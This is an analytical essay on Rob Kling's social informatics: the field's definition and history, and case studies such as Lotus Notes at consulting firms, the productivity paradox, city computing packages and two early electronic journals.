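# Rob Kling's definition and program of social informatics

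## What Kling meant by social informatics

Social informatics is an interdisciplinary field that studies how people design and use information technologies, and the consequences in particular institutions and cultures. Its researchers study computerization, the process by which an organization or a society adopts computer systems and arranges work around them, and ask how the people and institutions involved affect the results. The commonly used definition comes from Rob Kling, who died in 2003, and his colleagues. Kling studied computing in American local governments in the 1970s, worked in computer science at the University of California, Irvine, and later moved to the School of Library and Information Science at Indiana University, where he founded the Center for Social Informatics.

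Social informatics research is older than its name. In *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, an essay for the online magazine D-Lib, Kling (1999) counted some 25 years of it. The studies were hard to find because they were scattered across the journals of computer science, information systems, information science and several social sciences, and each field had its own vocabulary. Some called the work "social impacts of computing", while others called it "behavioral information systems research". Even specialists missed important studies, and working systems designers were less likely still to find them. Kling wanted one name that would help outsiders find the work, help specialists find each other, and get designers and social analysts talking.

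### Where the name came from

Kling dated the label to 1996, when several researchers at a workshop on the social aspects of digital libraries at the University of California, Los Angeles, realized they had no good term for their kind of research. They and their colleagues considered names such as "interpretive informatics" and "socio-technical systems". They settled on "social informatics", which Kling described as "the least offensive alternative of the group". Vehovar, in *Social Informatics*, quotes the Indiana center's account, which dates the conversations to February and March of that year and lists ten participants, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the sociologist Barry Wellman and the cultural historian Mark Poster. In the fall of 1997, the US National Science Foundation sponsored a further workshop, on "Advances in Organizational and Social Informatics", where participants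 agreed on the formal definition.

William Dutton, who had worked with Kling on the local government studies and was close enough to him to know, gives a different date. As Sheila Corrall reports in Ariadne's *Book Review* (2006), Dutton writes in his foreword to the book by Kling, Howard Rosenbaum and Steve Sawyer that Kling coined the term in the early 1980s but promoted it only a decade or more later. But according to the main text of the same book, the research community chose the name in 1996. Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014), in *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*, found that Kling and Suzanne Iacono did not yet clearly label their work as a body of social informatics in the papers they wrote together in the 1980s. Kling himself also described a group of people looking for a name, which would be odd if he had already had one for fifteen years. He may have used the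 phrase early on, but it was not yet the name of a field.

The term was already in use elsewhere. In Norway, the sociologist Stein Bråten described "socio-informatics" in 1982 as a domain between psychology, sociology and informatics, and the education ministry set up the subject at the University of Oslo in the mid-1980s. The University of Ljubljana in Slovenia opened a four-year degree in social informatics in 1985. In the Soviet Union, the philosopher A. D. Ursul published a paper titled "On the shaping of Social Informatics" in 1989. Rosenbaum, whose book with Kling had given the account dating the term to 1996, corrected it by describing these earlier cases in the opening chapter of Fichman and Rosenbaum's *Social Informatics* (2014). He takes part of this history from Vehovar, who teaches at Ljubljana and calls its program perhaps the oldest formal use of the term, so the two accounts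 are not fully independent. Still, given the Ljubljana degree and Ursul's paper, Kling's group cannot have been the first to use the term.

It is less clear whether they were the first with the idea, because people used the same term for different things. Half of the Ljubljana courses were in technical subjects such as statistics, computer science and survey methodology, and the program treated computers largely as a tool for social science. Ursul's idea was much closer to Kling's. He wrote about both the effect of computing on society and society's "reciprocal impact" on the development of informatics. In 1996 and 1997, the Americans added a definition that other researchers took up.

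### The definition, clause by clause

Kling's 1999 essay gives both a working and a formal definition of social informatics. The loose working definition is the body of research "that examines the social aspects of computerization". The formal one calls the field an interdisciplinary study of how people design and use information technologies and what consequences follow, and it requires researchers to consider the technologies' "interaction with institutional and cultural contexts". The 1997 workshop's version matches the formal one except that it has "information and communication technologies" (ICTs), which explicitly includes networks and telecommunications.

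*Design* covers the choices people make in building and setting up a system. Kling complained that managers made these choices by rules of thumb, such as buying the more advanced technology, that ignored where the system would be used. An insurer's claims system, a law firm's litigation system and a public library of medical bulletins call for different decisions about what data to keep, who gets access and how to train people. A designer first has to find out how people work in each place.

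*Uses* are what people do with a system, whether or not its makers intended it. Kling's example is medical information on the Web. Some people may read it to choose a doctor, and then trust that doctor more. Others may read it to bypass doctors altogether.

*Consequences* are what follows for work, organizations and other social relationships. Kling wanted to know under what conditions a consequence follows, and for whom. He avoided asking what "the impact" of computers would be because he rejected technological determinism, the view that a technology's features alone fix its social effects.

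The last clause, about *interaction with institutional and cultural contexts*, matters most. "Interaction" means that influence runs both ways, which Sawyer and Rosenbaum, in *Social Informatics in the Information Sciences*, call "mutual shaping". By context, Kling meant particular social relationships, for instance who in a firm gains by sharing what they know, and he insisted that he did not mean a vague cloud hanging over people and machines. The essay never explains how a cultural context differs from an institutional or a social one. In a note to *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, a reworked version of the essay, Kling (2000) concedes that specifying "the context" in a given situation takes careful analysis. That is reasonable, but it leaves each researcher to fill in a central term of the definition.

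Kling's test case is a survey that only counts how many people use the Internet for particular purposes. He did not consider this social informatics, because it leaves out the institutional and cultural contexts of those uses. The numbers may still be useful as part of a larger analysis, and Kling used them that way himself. He cites a 1995 survey in which 28.8 million Americans aged 16 and over had access to the Internet at work, school or home, and 16.4 million used it. To explain why some 12 million people had access but did not go online, someone has to study homes and workplaces, and Kling's essay goes on to do so with a field study of households.

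Kling held that social informatics is defined by its topic and some basic questions about that topic, so the test case cannot rule out surveys as a method. The bare Internet survey fails because of the question it asks, and a survey that asked how people's jobs or households affected their use could pass. Kling compared the field to urban studies and gerontology. A gerontologist can run a drug trial, analyze pension records or interview widowers, and all of it is gerontology because all of it is about aging. Sawyer and Rosenbaum contrast this with operations research, which people recognize by its techniques wherever they apply them. Social informatics has no such technique of its own. Its researchers borrow ethnography from anthropologists, theories of organization from sociologists and productivity statistics from economists.

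This openness makes a social informatics study harder to recognize than a regression or a randomized trial, because a reader has to judge whether the study has taken context seriously. The people who do such studies also often have stronger ties to a home discipline. Kling knew colleagues whose research fitted comfortably within social informatics, but he expected them to resist the label because it would not help them compete for money and good students in their own departments.

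The definition has lasted all the same. Kling's 2005 book with Rosenbaum and Sawyer repeats it, and Meyer, Shankar and colleagues, in *The Social Informatics of Knowledge*, asked contributors to a 2019 journal issue to start from it. They define social informatics more briefly as the study of the interdependencies among people, digital technologies and the contexts in which people use them.

### Analytical, critical and normative research

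The participants at the 1997 workshop also sorted the research by its aim. *Analytical* work develops theories about ICTs in their contexts, or collects evidence that contributes to such theories. Sawyer and Rosenbaum's example is a 1980 article in which Kling compared theoretical perspectives on computing in organizations. *Normative* work produces recommendations for professionals or policymakers. Their example is participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it. A single study can combine these aims.

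*Critical* is the hardest of the terms to define, and Kling worded it differently in 1999 and 2000. In 1999 he described critical research as examining a technology without automatically adopting the goals and beliefs of the groups that commission, design or implement it. He added that researchers should look from several perspectives, including the designers', and should study breakdowns and losses of service as well as the ideal case. In 2000 he described it as examining a technology from the perspectives of the people who might use it "rather than those of the groups" that commission, design or implement it.

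Under the 1999 wording, a researcher withholds agreement, investigates, and may conclude that the managers who bought the system were right. In the 2000 wording, the researcher starts from one party's point of view, which is narrower than it seems because a computer system also affects many people who never use it.

A study by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, which Sawyer and Rosenbaum retell as their example of critical research, shows why this matters. A law firm had begun developing an expert system, a program that applies written rules in place of a specialist's judgment, to take over all the coding of documents for use as evidence in civil lawsuits. Suchman examined how clerks did this coding by hand and learned that it often took far more complex judgments than a rule-based program could make. She recommended that the firm build a system to help the clerks instead of replacing them.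 In the paper behind the example, *Supporting articulation work*, Suchman (1994) argues more generally that technologies succeed only with "articulation work", roughly the effort of fitting tasks, tools and people together. She also describes a design project that tried to respect the judgment this work involves.

The 1999 wording fits the case well, because Suchman examined the firm's belief that coding was mechanical instead of accepting it. The 2000 wording fits awkwardly, because full automation would have displaced the clerks, who become users of the new system only in the design that Suchman proposed. Sawyer and Rosenbaum kept the 1999 wording, and Kling went back to it in 2002, so it is the better guide to what he meant. The study also shows how the aims combine, since Suchman questioned the firm's premise, drew a general idea from what she saw and ended with advice. Her finding, however,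 covers only one firm and programs that follow written rules.

### Two objections

Tom Wilson, editor of the journal Information Research, objected to the word "informatics". In a 2006 review of the book by Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer, he traced it to the Soviet information scientist A. I. Mikhailov, who in 1966 defined informatics as a discipline that studies the structure and properties of scientific information, a definition that does not involve computers. In Wilson's account, the French then distorted the word to mean computer science. In "social informatics" it seems to mean computer applications, which could lead a newcomer to assume, wrongly, that the field is about computer applications in social settings.

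This history is shaky. According to Rosenbaum's chapter, the German computer scientist Karl Steinbuch coined *Informatik* in 1957 for automatic information processing. Vehovar credits *informatique* to Dreyfus in 1962, for the use of computers to store and process information. Both terms predate 1966, so the computing sense was not a corruption of Mikhailov's.

Wilson's other point, that the name misleads, is stronger, and Vehovar makes it too. Medical informatics is the application of computing to medicine, so by analogy social informatics should be the application of computing to the social sciences. The German term *Sozialinformatik* does refer to computing for the social care system. Kling died before Wilson wrote, but he had partly conceded the point in 1999, when he said people were right to be wary of catchy new terms whose connotations can mislead. He defended the label as a pointer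 and a banner, and it only has to be recognizable to serve those purposes.

Ronald Day, of the same school at Indiana, considers the critical impulse the foundation of Kling's project. Kling compared what enthusiasts and professionals claimed for computers with what happened when people used them. But the standard definitions present social informatics as empirical and problem-driven, and some of Kling's own critical writing is neither. When Kling analyzed the genres in which people write about computerization, or the ideologies of the movements that promote it, he interpreted texts and concepts rather than gathering data as a quantitative social scientist would, and he was not looking for a solution. Day concludes that "empirical" must include interpretive and historical work, or else part of Kling's output falls outside his own field. Day would go further than Kling did and ask how the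 idea of "information" became so influential.

Day's broader interpretation is consistent with the formal definition, which prescribes no method, and a close reading of what people write about computers is also a kind of evidence. It fits less well with how Kling and his successors described the work. Kling wrote that researchers wanted reliable knowledge "based on systematic empirical research", and Sanfilippo and Fichman trace the critical orientation to an impulse to answer thin arguments about technology with well-evidenced ones. Most of the field did not adopt Day's interpretation.

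## Why the same technology has different effects

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers who studied computers at work usually asked what effects the machines would have, such as whether they would make office jobs better or worse, or give top managers more or less power. Kling summed up the answers as "sometimes X, and sometimes Y", and based his argument against technological determinism on that result. If the same kind of system improves some jobs and spoils others, its features alone cannot explain the difference. So a researcher has to ask when each effect occurs, for whom, and under what conditions.

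### From impacts to conditions

Kling's first example is clerical work. On average, clerks fared worse than professionals under computerization, but their experience varied. Secretaries, whom he calls "the aristocrats of the clerical class", sometimes had greater improvements in their working lives than the people, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies. He attributes much of the difference to the power each occupation had in the workplace.

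Some writers expected computers to centralize organizations by giving senior managers a detailed view of the shop floor, the editorial room or the classroom, while others expected computers to decentralize them. Researchers found some organizations that had become more centralized and others that had become less so, and Kling cites reviews by John King and Joey George in which simple determinism did not hold up. Computers' effect on paper use also varied. Airlines could do without paper tickets, because reissuing them cost money and passengers seldom wrote on them. Laser printer sales kept rising despite predictions of paperless offices, because people who compare and mark up long documents find paper easier to work with.

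The field calls these paradoxical effects, meaning that the same kind of technology has opposite outcomes in different settings or for different groups. They show that the technology has no fixed effect, though it can still have an average one. Kling's own remark about clerks describes an average, and a company deciding whether to buy a system may reasonably want to know the average before it looks at its own circumstances.

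Kling contrasted this way of working with punditry, using Wired magazine as his main example. In its January 1998 issue, the journalist George Gilder wrote that computing power had grown a hundred millionfold since the 1950s, and the computer scientist Danny Hillis described the transformation to a new civilization in a few paragraphs. Kling granted that the best pundits are entertaining and quick, but objected that they rely on anecdotes and their own experience without going on to the analysis that should follow.

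A year later, Kling took up the prediction that Internet courses would soon eliminate most colleges with a campus. He asked who would prefer which kind of education. An adult who lives far from a suitable university might want an online course, but a teenager who wants a social life as well as a degree might not, nor might a student whose field needs expensive laboratory equipment. Because magazine futurists are easy to refute, Kling needed a case in which a competent organization had acted on deterministic beliefs.

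### Lotus Notes at two consulting firms

Kling's example was Lotus Notes, a program that groups could use for e-mail, discussions, electronic publishing or shared libraries of documents. In 1989 a large consulting firm bought 10,000 copies. The firm had thousands of consultants across North America, and a team in Boston might be working on much the same problem as a team in Toronto or San Francisco, with no easy way to share what either had learned. The executive in charge of information technology thought Notes was so powerful that consultants would adopt it without persuasion. He wanted to install it quickly and let them find their own uses for it. He thought examples might even stunt their imaginations.

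The junior consultants, or associates, hardly used Notes. Kling attributed this to how the firm paid and promoted them. Associates had to bill nearly all their time to clients, and learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours. At about $150 an hour, an associate had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for training on a program of unproven value, because the firm gave them no account to bill for the time. Associates also faced "up or out" reviews every two years, when the firm either promoted or dismissed them. At major firms, about half lost their jobs at each of the first few reviews. Those who lasted could hope for a partnership, worth over $300,000 a year.

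Partners had something like academic tenure, so they could safely experiment. They used Notes modestly, often for e-mail and the occasional memo. Kling took this as evidence against the idea of a "Nintendo generation," in which young people raised on electronic games will pick up any new system without training. At this firm, the young consultants had less reason to learn Notes than the middle-aged and elderly partners.

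Two other groups used Notes heavily. The information technology staff had secure jobs and joint projects to document, and many of them liked new software. The tax consultants in Washington followed Congress and the Internal Revenue Service and sent advice to the firm's other offices. Their pay did not depend on billable hours, and Notes let them show colleagues that the Washington office was more than overhead.

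Ernst & Young, a rival firm, used the same software differently. It set up a Center for Business Knowledge to organize what its consultants knew, and by 1997 it had 22 networks of consultants across its offices, each devoted to an industry, a technology or a type of organizational reform. Each network had someone whose half-time job was to write up insights from projects in Notes, press colleagues to add their own and prune the results. Kling added in 2000 that these people came from the consulting offices on six-month assignments and expected the expertise they gained to help their careers when they returned.

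### What Orlikowski found

In a note to the 1999 essay, Kling explains that his account of the first firm combines a report by the journalist Mark Mehler, who named the firm as Price Waterhouse, with a study by Wanda Orlikowski of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had disguised it. He acknowledged that pseudonyms often protect such research, but he named the firm because the business press had reported the bulk purchase and he thought the firm's identity was widely known. In 2000 he went back to a pseudonym, "Alpha Consulting".

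The merger matters because the groups Kling compares do not all come from one study. *Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) does not mention the tax consultants, for whom Kling cites Mehler, or give the 20 to 30 hours or the $150 rate. One of Orlikowski's interviewees mentions 15 hours over a year, which would come to $2,250 at the same rate. The point about billing still holds with the smaller figure, but the comparison between tax consultants and associates is within a single firm only if Kling identified that firm correctly.

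Orlikowski studied one large office from February to June 1991, starting before Notes arrived. She conducted 91 interviews, 59 with people in the consulting practice and 32 with technology staff, and observed meetings and training classes. Her table of interviews lists principals (the firm's partners), managers, senior consultants and administrators, but nobody from the lowest consulting rank, so the evidence about "junior" consultants comes from people above that rank. She warned that her findings covered only expectations and early use in one office, and might change.

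Managers and senior consultants did tell her about the billing problem, saying that they could not charge the time to anyone and would not give up their weekends. But she gave equal weight to what people thought Notes was. Shortly before installation, some had never heard what it was for, and one asked whether it was a new version of 1-2-3, the Lotus spreadsheet. Training consisted of a videotape and workbook, or up to four hours in a classroom, and taught the program's functions without showing how a team might use them. People therefore treated Notes as another personal tool.

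Consultants also worried that a colleague in another city would rely on something they had written, out of context, and that they would be blamed if it was wrong. The office had set no rules on confidentiality or on who was responsible for the contents of a database. The consultants were competing with each other, too. One, who was trying to develop an expertise that would make him or her stand out, said of sharing it, "you'd get the credit not me".

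Competition over promotion fits Kling's idea of incentives, but it is a different problem from billing. A training account would have paid for the associates' 20 hours without giving them a reason to share the knowledge they hoped to be promoted for. Confusion about Notes was a third problem, since even people with every reason to share would have needed to learn that the software was for sharing.

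### What the comparison can support

The two firms are enough to refute the strong claim that buying Notes will by itself make consultants share what they know, since one counterexample would do. A determinist could still reply that the effect takes time. Orlikowski observed the first months of use, while *Knowledge Management at Ernst & Young* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) describes the results of a six-year effort. An undated best-practices guide from Linkage Inc. dates the start of that effort to 1994, but either way Ernst & Young had worked on it for years. Kling conceded that both firms might have changed since the studies he used.

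The two cases cannot show that incentives made the difference, because Ernst & Young also had dedicated staff, edited databases and a plan. Linkage Inc. puts the firm's knowledge organization at 650 people, though at a later date than Kling's account. Any of these factors might explain why the system worked, and Kling chose his explanation after he knew how each case turned out.

Comparing groups inside the first firm removes some of these differences, since everyone there got the same program from the same executive. But other differences remain, because the technology staff liked software and the tax consultants already broadcast advice as part of their job. Partners and associates are the closest match, but Orlikowski reports that the executive had deliberately sought the principals' support first, so the partners, who also had safer jobs, had heard more of the sales talk.

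A third case is further evidence that the same technology can have different effects, but it doesn't establish why. Orlikowski (1995), in *Evolving with Notes*, followed the customer support department of a software company she calls Zeta. The department answered technical questions by telephone, and in 1992 it ran two pilots of a Notes system for tracking calls before adopting it. When she interviewed 37 people there in 1994, support specialists were recording each step they took on a problem, which helped them and their colleagues resolve later calls. An earlier study of the department had credited its success to the pilots, close work with users and a cooperative culture. Consultants at Alpha had none of these, and they also did a different job. To isolate the effect of incentives, a firm would have to change them in only some offices while keeping software and training the same in all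 of them.

### The productivity paradox

Kling also made this argument at the national level, using productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". By the late 1980s, American firms were spending about half their capital budgets on computers and telecommunications. Yet output per hour in nonfarm business grew by only 1.1 percent a year from 1973 to 1996, down from 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, according to figures Kling took from Webb (1998), in *National Productivity Statistics*. Over 23 years, growth of 1.1 percent a year raises output per hour by about 29 percent, while growth of 2.8 percent would raise it by about 89 percent.

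Economists suggested that computers might not have raised measured productivity because output was measured badly, there were still too few computers to matter, the benefits were delayed, or managers were wasting money. Kling and other organizational analysts studied how people used the computers. Managers asked for more reports in finer detail, authors wrote more drafts, and everyone lost time to malfunctions. The extra work might well improve the reports and manuscripts, but it would not raise the ratio of output to inputs, which the National Research Council calls throughput productivity in *Organizational Linkages* (1994). Kling concluded that many organizations lose value when they computerize because they build systems that fail or do not suit people's work, or because they underestimate the skill needed to use them.

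Kling gives inconsistent figures for the growth of American labor productivity. Shortly after giving a sourced rate of 1.1 percent, he writes, without a source, that it had grown "2-4% per year in this period". His argument depends on the lower rate, because the higher range includes the 2.8 percent of the 1960s and would leave little slowdown to explain. He may have had particular years or industries in mind when he gave the range. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity gains led by durables manufacturing* (1999), put growth in 1998 at 2.2 percent for nonfarm business and 4.3 percent for manufacturing, but those figures cover only one year.

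The paradox was also weakening as he wrote. In an early paper, *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt estimated gross returns on computers of over 50 percent a year and concluded that any paradox had disappeared by 1987-1991 among the large firms in their sample. National productivity growth then recovered to nearly its pre-1973 rate in the late 1990s. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt cited estimates that computers were adding about one percentage point a year to output growth, up from 0.3 points in the 1970s and 1980s. Productivity growth slowed again from the mid-2000s, although firms had more computers than ever. The national rate depends on too many things to show how well organizations use their computers, and Kling should have put less weight on it.

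Evidence from individual firms has supported Kling's argument better. He cited an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Hitt that, among firms that used computers heavily, those with unsuitable organizations were 10 percent less productive than those with suitable ones. The badly organized firms were even less productive than firms that used computers less. In their 2000 review, Brynjolfsson and Hitt gave a smaller figure for a similar comparison, with firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralized decision-making about 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one of them. The measured benefits of computers were also two to eight times larger over longer periods than over a single year, which the two economists thought might reflect the time it takes to reorganize.

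They retell a case that shows how this can happen. A medical products manufacturer they call MacroMed bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. Its workers still believed that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products, so they ran the new equipment much like the old. Management eventually moved the machines to a new site and staffed it with handpicked young employees who had not learned the old habits. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Being young was an advantage for workers at MacroMed, although it had been a handicap at the consulting firm.

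*The Extroverted Firm* (Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 2011) reported a stricter condition. Firms that combined computers, decentralization and "external focus", roughly attention to what is happening outside the firm, were significantly more productive, while firms with only one or two of these did no better than firms with none. This strongly supports Kling's view that good technology alone is not enough, though the support is not fully independent because Brynjolfsson and Hitt worked on all these studies. The result may also arise because well-run firms are more likely to buy computers and to decentralize. In their 2000 review, Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought causation ran in both directions.

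The same research also limits Kling's conclusion. Computers paid off on average across hundreds of large firms, though the return varied with how a firm was organized. A manager in 1999 who read only about the paradox might have wrongly put off buying computers.

### Whether "it depends" explains anything

A skeptic could accept that effects vary and still object that "it depends on the context" explains nothing, because any result is consistent with it. Whether or not consultants share their knowledge, the result can be attributed to context. Kling recognized this problem. He wrote that researchers ought not only to document the various consequences of computerization "but also to theorize them", and he offered incentive systems as a concept that could connect the Notes cases.

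Kling uses the concept of incentives very broadly. Partners experimented with Notes because their jobs were secure. Tax consultants were also protected, but they used it because they needed to prove their worth, which sounds like insecurity. The technology staff enjoyed it. If safety, worry and enjoyment all count as incentives to use a program, it is hard to imagine a group whose behavior would contradict the theory.

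The explanation can be made more precise by splitting it into two conditions. People need time to learn the system without losing pay or promotion, and they need to gain something from sharing. Associates had neither and hardly used Notes. Partners had the time but no pressing reason to share, and used it modestly. The tax consultants, the technology staff and Ernst & Young's half-time editors had both. The popularity of e-mail also fits. Orlikowski found that the office took it up widely and enthusiastically, that e-mail and browsing took only a few minutes a day, and that neither required anyone to give away expertise.

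This version was drawn from the same cases, so fitting them does not test it. But it predicts that if a firm paid for its associates' training and kept promoting them for what they alone knew, they would learn Notes and still keep their best ideas to themselves. If they shared those ideas freely, the theory would be wrong. Orlikowski's evidence about confusion suggests that it could also fail where people have the time and the motive to use the program but never understand what it is for.

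Kling's own earlier work had a better example of a theory that explains why effects vary. In the American cities they studied in the 1970s, Kling and his colleagues found that computing tended to strengthen whichever groups already controlled it, a pattern they called "reinforcement politics". In some cities the controlling group was a central finance department or the city manager's office, and in others it was separate departments such as police or planning. This rule could explain why some organizations became more centralized with computers and others less. It could be refuted by any city where a new system shifted power to a group that had little say over it.

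Orlikowski later took a different approach in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, arguing that people create the structures that shape their use of a technology as they work with it day to day. This helps a researcher describe how two offices come to use the same software differently, but it is less help to a manager who wants to know beforehand how an office will use it. Kling hedged on the same point when he wrote that concepts drawn from such cases should help "to predict (or at least understand)" how people use technology. The Notes cases help us understand that use. The productivity studies come closer to prediction because they specify the conditions in advance and test them across many firms, though they have to reduce a firm's social relationships to a few survey scores to do it.

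## Computer systems as networks of people and equipment

Incentives help explain who used Lotus Notes, but they are only one part of what surrounds a computer system. Kling's model for describing the whole arrangement goes back to the local government study. In the 1970s he and his colleagues set out to learn the "impacts" of computerized information systems on city employees' work, their dealings with clients and who held power, but during the study they changed their minds about what a computer system was.

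### The local computing package

A city planner who wanted a new report from the computer needed other people as well as the machine. Someone had to approve the request, someone had to write the program, and the planner's department might have to pay for the work under the city's pricing scheme. Kling and Dutton called this combination of equipment, people and policies the "local computing package". In the 2000 article, Kling lists six elements:

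- people, in their roles and relationships with each other and with the rest of the package
- hardware, including telecommunications equipment
- software, from operating systems to application programs
- techniques, such as management science models or voting schemes
- support resources, meaning training and help
- information structures, meaning the content, the people who provide it, and the rules on who may use it and how

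Each city's package depended on who already had power there. Where a central office was strong, the programmers often worked in a central unit. In more decentralized cities, many departments had their own computers and programmers, and these programmers built more systems to help department managers understand and control their own operations.

The package also influenced city politics. It affected which systems a city had and how the city set them up, and officials used those systems in decisions such as the annual budget hearings. For instance, a finance department that controls the programmers can ask for figures that support its case, while a rival department has to wait its turn. In this way, computing came to produce the pattern of reinforcement politics.

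Kling gives no count of cities in the article, so readers cannot tell how often the pattern failed. It is also hard to tell whether computers reinforced a finance department's power, because a department that was powerful before it had computers might have stayed just as powerful without them. To rule that out, a researcher would need to look at similar cities that had computerized much less. The first half of the argument, that power shaped the package, is easier to accept because the researchers could see who employed the programmers.

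### From tool to network

Kling's name for the view he had given up was the "tool model", in which an ICT is a separate tool with direct effects. His 2000 article has a table, adapted from work with Roberta Lamb, that compares it with the sociotechnical model. These are five of its eleven rows, slightly reworded:

| | Tool model | Sociotechnical model |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Happens once | Is a continuing social process |
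| Effects | Direct and immediate | Indirect, over different time scales |
| Politics | Bad or irrelevant | Central, and sometimes enabling |
| Incentives to change | No problem | May conflict, and may need restructuring |
| Infrastructure | Fully supportive | People must add skill and work |

A manager who believes the left-hand column budgets only for buying and installing a system. In the right-hand column, people keep asking for changes after the purchase, and someone has to make them. The row on effects implies that a system's first months are a poor basis for judging it, because a new program may first change who talks to whom and only later change what the organization produces. Politics can be enabling because a powerful sponsor can get reluctant departments to cooperate. The row on incentives sums up the Notes case. The last row covers the trainers, installers and repairers whom buyers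 tend to forget.

Kling then distinguished two versions of the sociotechnical view. In ordinary "social shaping" research, people choose a technology, configure it and develop ways of using it, but the technology remains a product of engineering, fully separable from people's relationships. Reinforcement politics is a theory of this kind. In the "highly intertwined" version, which Kling called the sociotechnical interaction network (STIN), the technology in use and the social world around it constitute each other.

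Kling's example is a Web discussion board for a university class. Setting the board's software access controls also means deciding who may speak, and the social rule on whether students may post jokes or advertisements determines what kind of board the class has. He applied the same reasoning to Indiana University, which without its buildings, heating, kitchens and records would be some 35,000 students and their teachers "foraging for food" in the wooded hills of Bloomington. Kling said "highly" rather than "completely" intertwined because he did not think this was true of every technology. He offered the idea as a good working assumption, especially for complex technologies.

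The versions differ less than they appear to. A researcher who treats technology and the social world as separate can still say that the software enforces a rule about who may speak. The intertwined version is mainly useful as a reminder to look inside the software for such rules, which someone studying only the class or only the program could miss.

In his 1999 essay, Kling listed the same six elements as parts of a "socio-technical system". By 2000 he preferred "network", and explained in a note that these arrangements are open-ended and not designed. He borrowed the distinction from the historian Paul Edwards, for whom a network is loosely organized, often poorly integrated, and made of parts that may also belong to other networks. A city's computing had neither the boundary nor the designer that "system" suggests. A company that sells computers to one city also sells them to others, and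 a police department answers to the courts as well as to city hall.

### Two electronic journals

Kling demonstrates the model mainly by comparing two scientific journals that started on the Web in 1997. Both posted articles for public comment before deciding whether to accept them, and the software worked at both.

Erik Sandewall, a pioneer of artificial intelligence research in Scandinavia, drafted the plan for the journal Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). The board of a scientific society, the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, accepted the plan in January 1997, before the journal had any articles, according to ETAI's account of its founding, *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*. Each submission went through three months of public discussion, in which researchers signed their questions and authors replied. The author could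 then revise the article before confidential peer review. Kling read several of these discussions and found only a few questions on each article, but they were searching, and some included elaborate counterexamples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences printed the accepted articles once a year.

Zoltan Nadasdy, a postdoctoral researcher at Rutgers University, designed the Electronic Journal of Cognitive and Brain Sciences (EJCBS) to run without editors. His software turned each submission into a Web page, where readers rated it anonymously. At the end of the month, the software averaged the scores to decide whether to accept the article. Kling adds in his other 2000 article, for the journal Prometheus, that EJCBS had no endorsement from any scientific organization and covered 18 fields, from anthropology to the theory of automata. Nadasdy invited about 100 senior scientists to contribute.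 A few sent encouraging comments, but none submitted an article.

By Kling's count, ETAI had accepted 58 articles by the end of 1999, while EJCBS had posted six and accepted none. He explained the difference by the people each journal connected. Authors in ETAI could expect leading European researchers to notice their work, which attracted them but also risked public embarrassment if the article was weak, whereas authors in EJCBS could expect only votes from strangers. Nadasdy came close to a pure statement of the tool model when he told Kling that he had shown the concept worked and that "people just have to come around to use it".

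The figure of 58 is doubtful. In the 1999 essay, Kling wrote that ETAI had accepted five articles in 1997 and received eight submissions in 1998. If all these figures are right, the journal must have accepted about 45 articles in 1999, yet Kling does not remark on the increase. He may have changed what he counted. In a note to the 2000 article, he observes that other refereed electronic journals "also publish only a few articles per year", and gives the example of the Chicago Journal of Theoretical Computer Science, which published between four and six a year from 1995 to 1997. This comparison fits the lower figures better, since it would be odd for a journal accepting 19 articles a year. Even a small count depends on what one includes, since the 1997 volume, as listed in dblp's *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), Volume 1*, opens with Sandewall's own article on how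 the journal publishes and reviews. The contrast with EJCBS holds on either count, but it is much less striking at five articles against none.

ETAI did not last long either. A notice on the journal's website, ETAI (2006), says it was "quite active" from 1997 to 2000 and tapered off during 2001 and 2002. By 2006 the site was an archive, and its organizers were considering a revival. A library record for ECCAI's *Electronic transactions on artificial intelligence* (1997), based on a visit to the site in October 2002, lists the 2001 volume as the latest consulted, which fits this account. When Kling last counted EJCBS's articles, in mid-2000, there were still six, all by three authors.

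Kling was therefore right about which journal was livelier when he wrote. But he also said that a working journal needs "a continuing stream of authors and readers", and ETAI was failing by that standard within about two years. A respected board and signed discussion may be enough to start a journal but not to keep it going. They also require continuing work from busy people, the burden Nadasdy was trying to remove.

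The comparison has the same weakness as the one between the consulting firms, because the journals differed in too many ways at once. They had different fields, sponsors, scopes and review methods, and their founders had very different standing. Kling is also inconsistent about one difference. He says that EJCBS authors had no forum in which to respond to readers, but he quotes Nadasdy's promise to let anyone post letters and "allow authors to answer them immediately". If Nadasdy did provide this, both journals offered discussion, but nobody used it at EJCBS. That would strengthen Kling's point about people but weaken his point about design.

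The highly intertwined model is also unnecessary for the case of electronic journals. Kling introduces it as especially helpful for them, but he returns to the six elements of the computing package to analyze them, and by his own account those elements keep equipment and social relationships separate.

### Access to the Internet

Kling also used the model to argue about public policy. In the late 1990s, American politicians, including Vice President Al Gore, were promoting network connections for schools, libraries and clinics. Kling called the physical availability of suitable equipment "technological access". He contrasted it with "social access", the know-how, money and technical skill that people need to use the equipment.

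His best evidence came from HomeNet, a field trial of home Internet use by Sara Kiesler and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Over 70 percent of the households called the project's help desk. They had trouble with telephone lines, software settings, mice, scroll bars and menus, and they often blamed themselves when they got a busy signal. That figure probably understates the difficulty, since the callers included some of the more sophisticated users, and less sophisticated ones gave up when they got stuck. The researchers had expected initial computer skill to matter less as people gained experience, but after a year it still limited their Internet use, across age groups and for both men and women.

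Families with teenagers used the Internet much more than other families, and Kling suspected that the teenagers were acting as technical support for their parents. This is compatible with his attack on the idea of a "Nintendo generation", despite a slight tension, because a teenager at home has the time to tinker that a junior consultant lacked.

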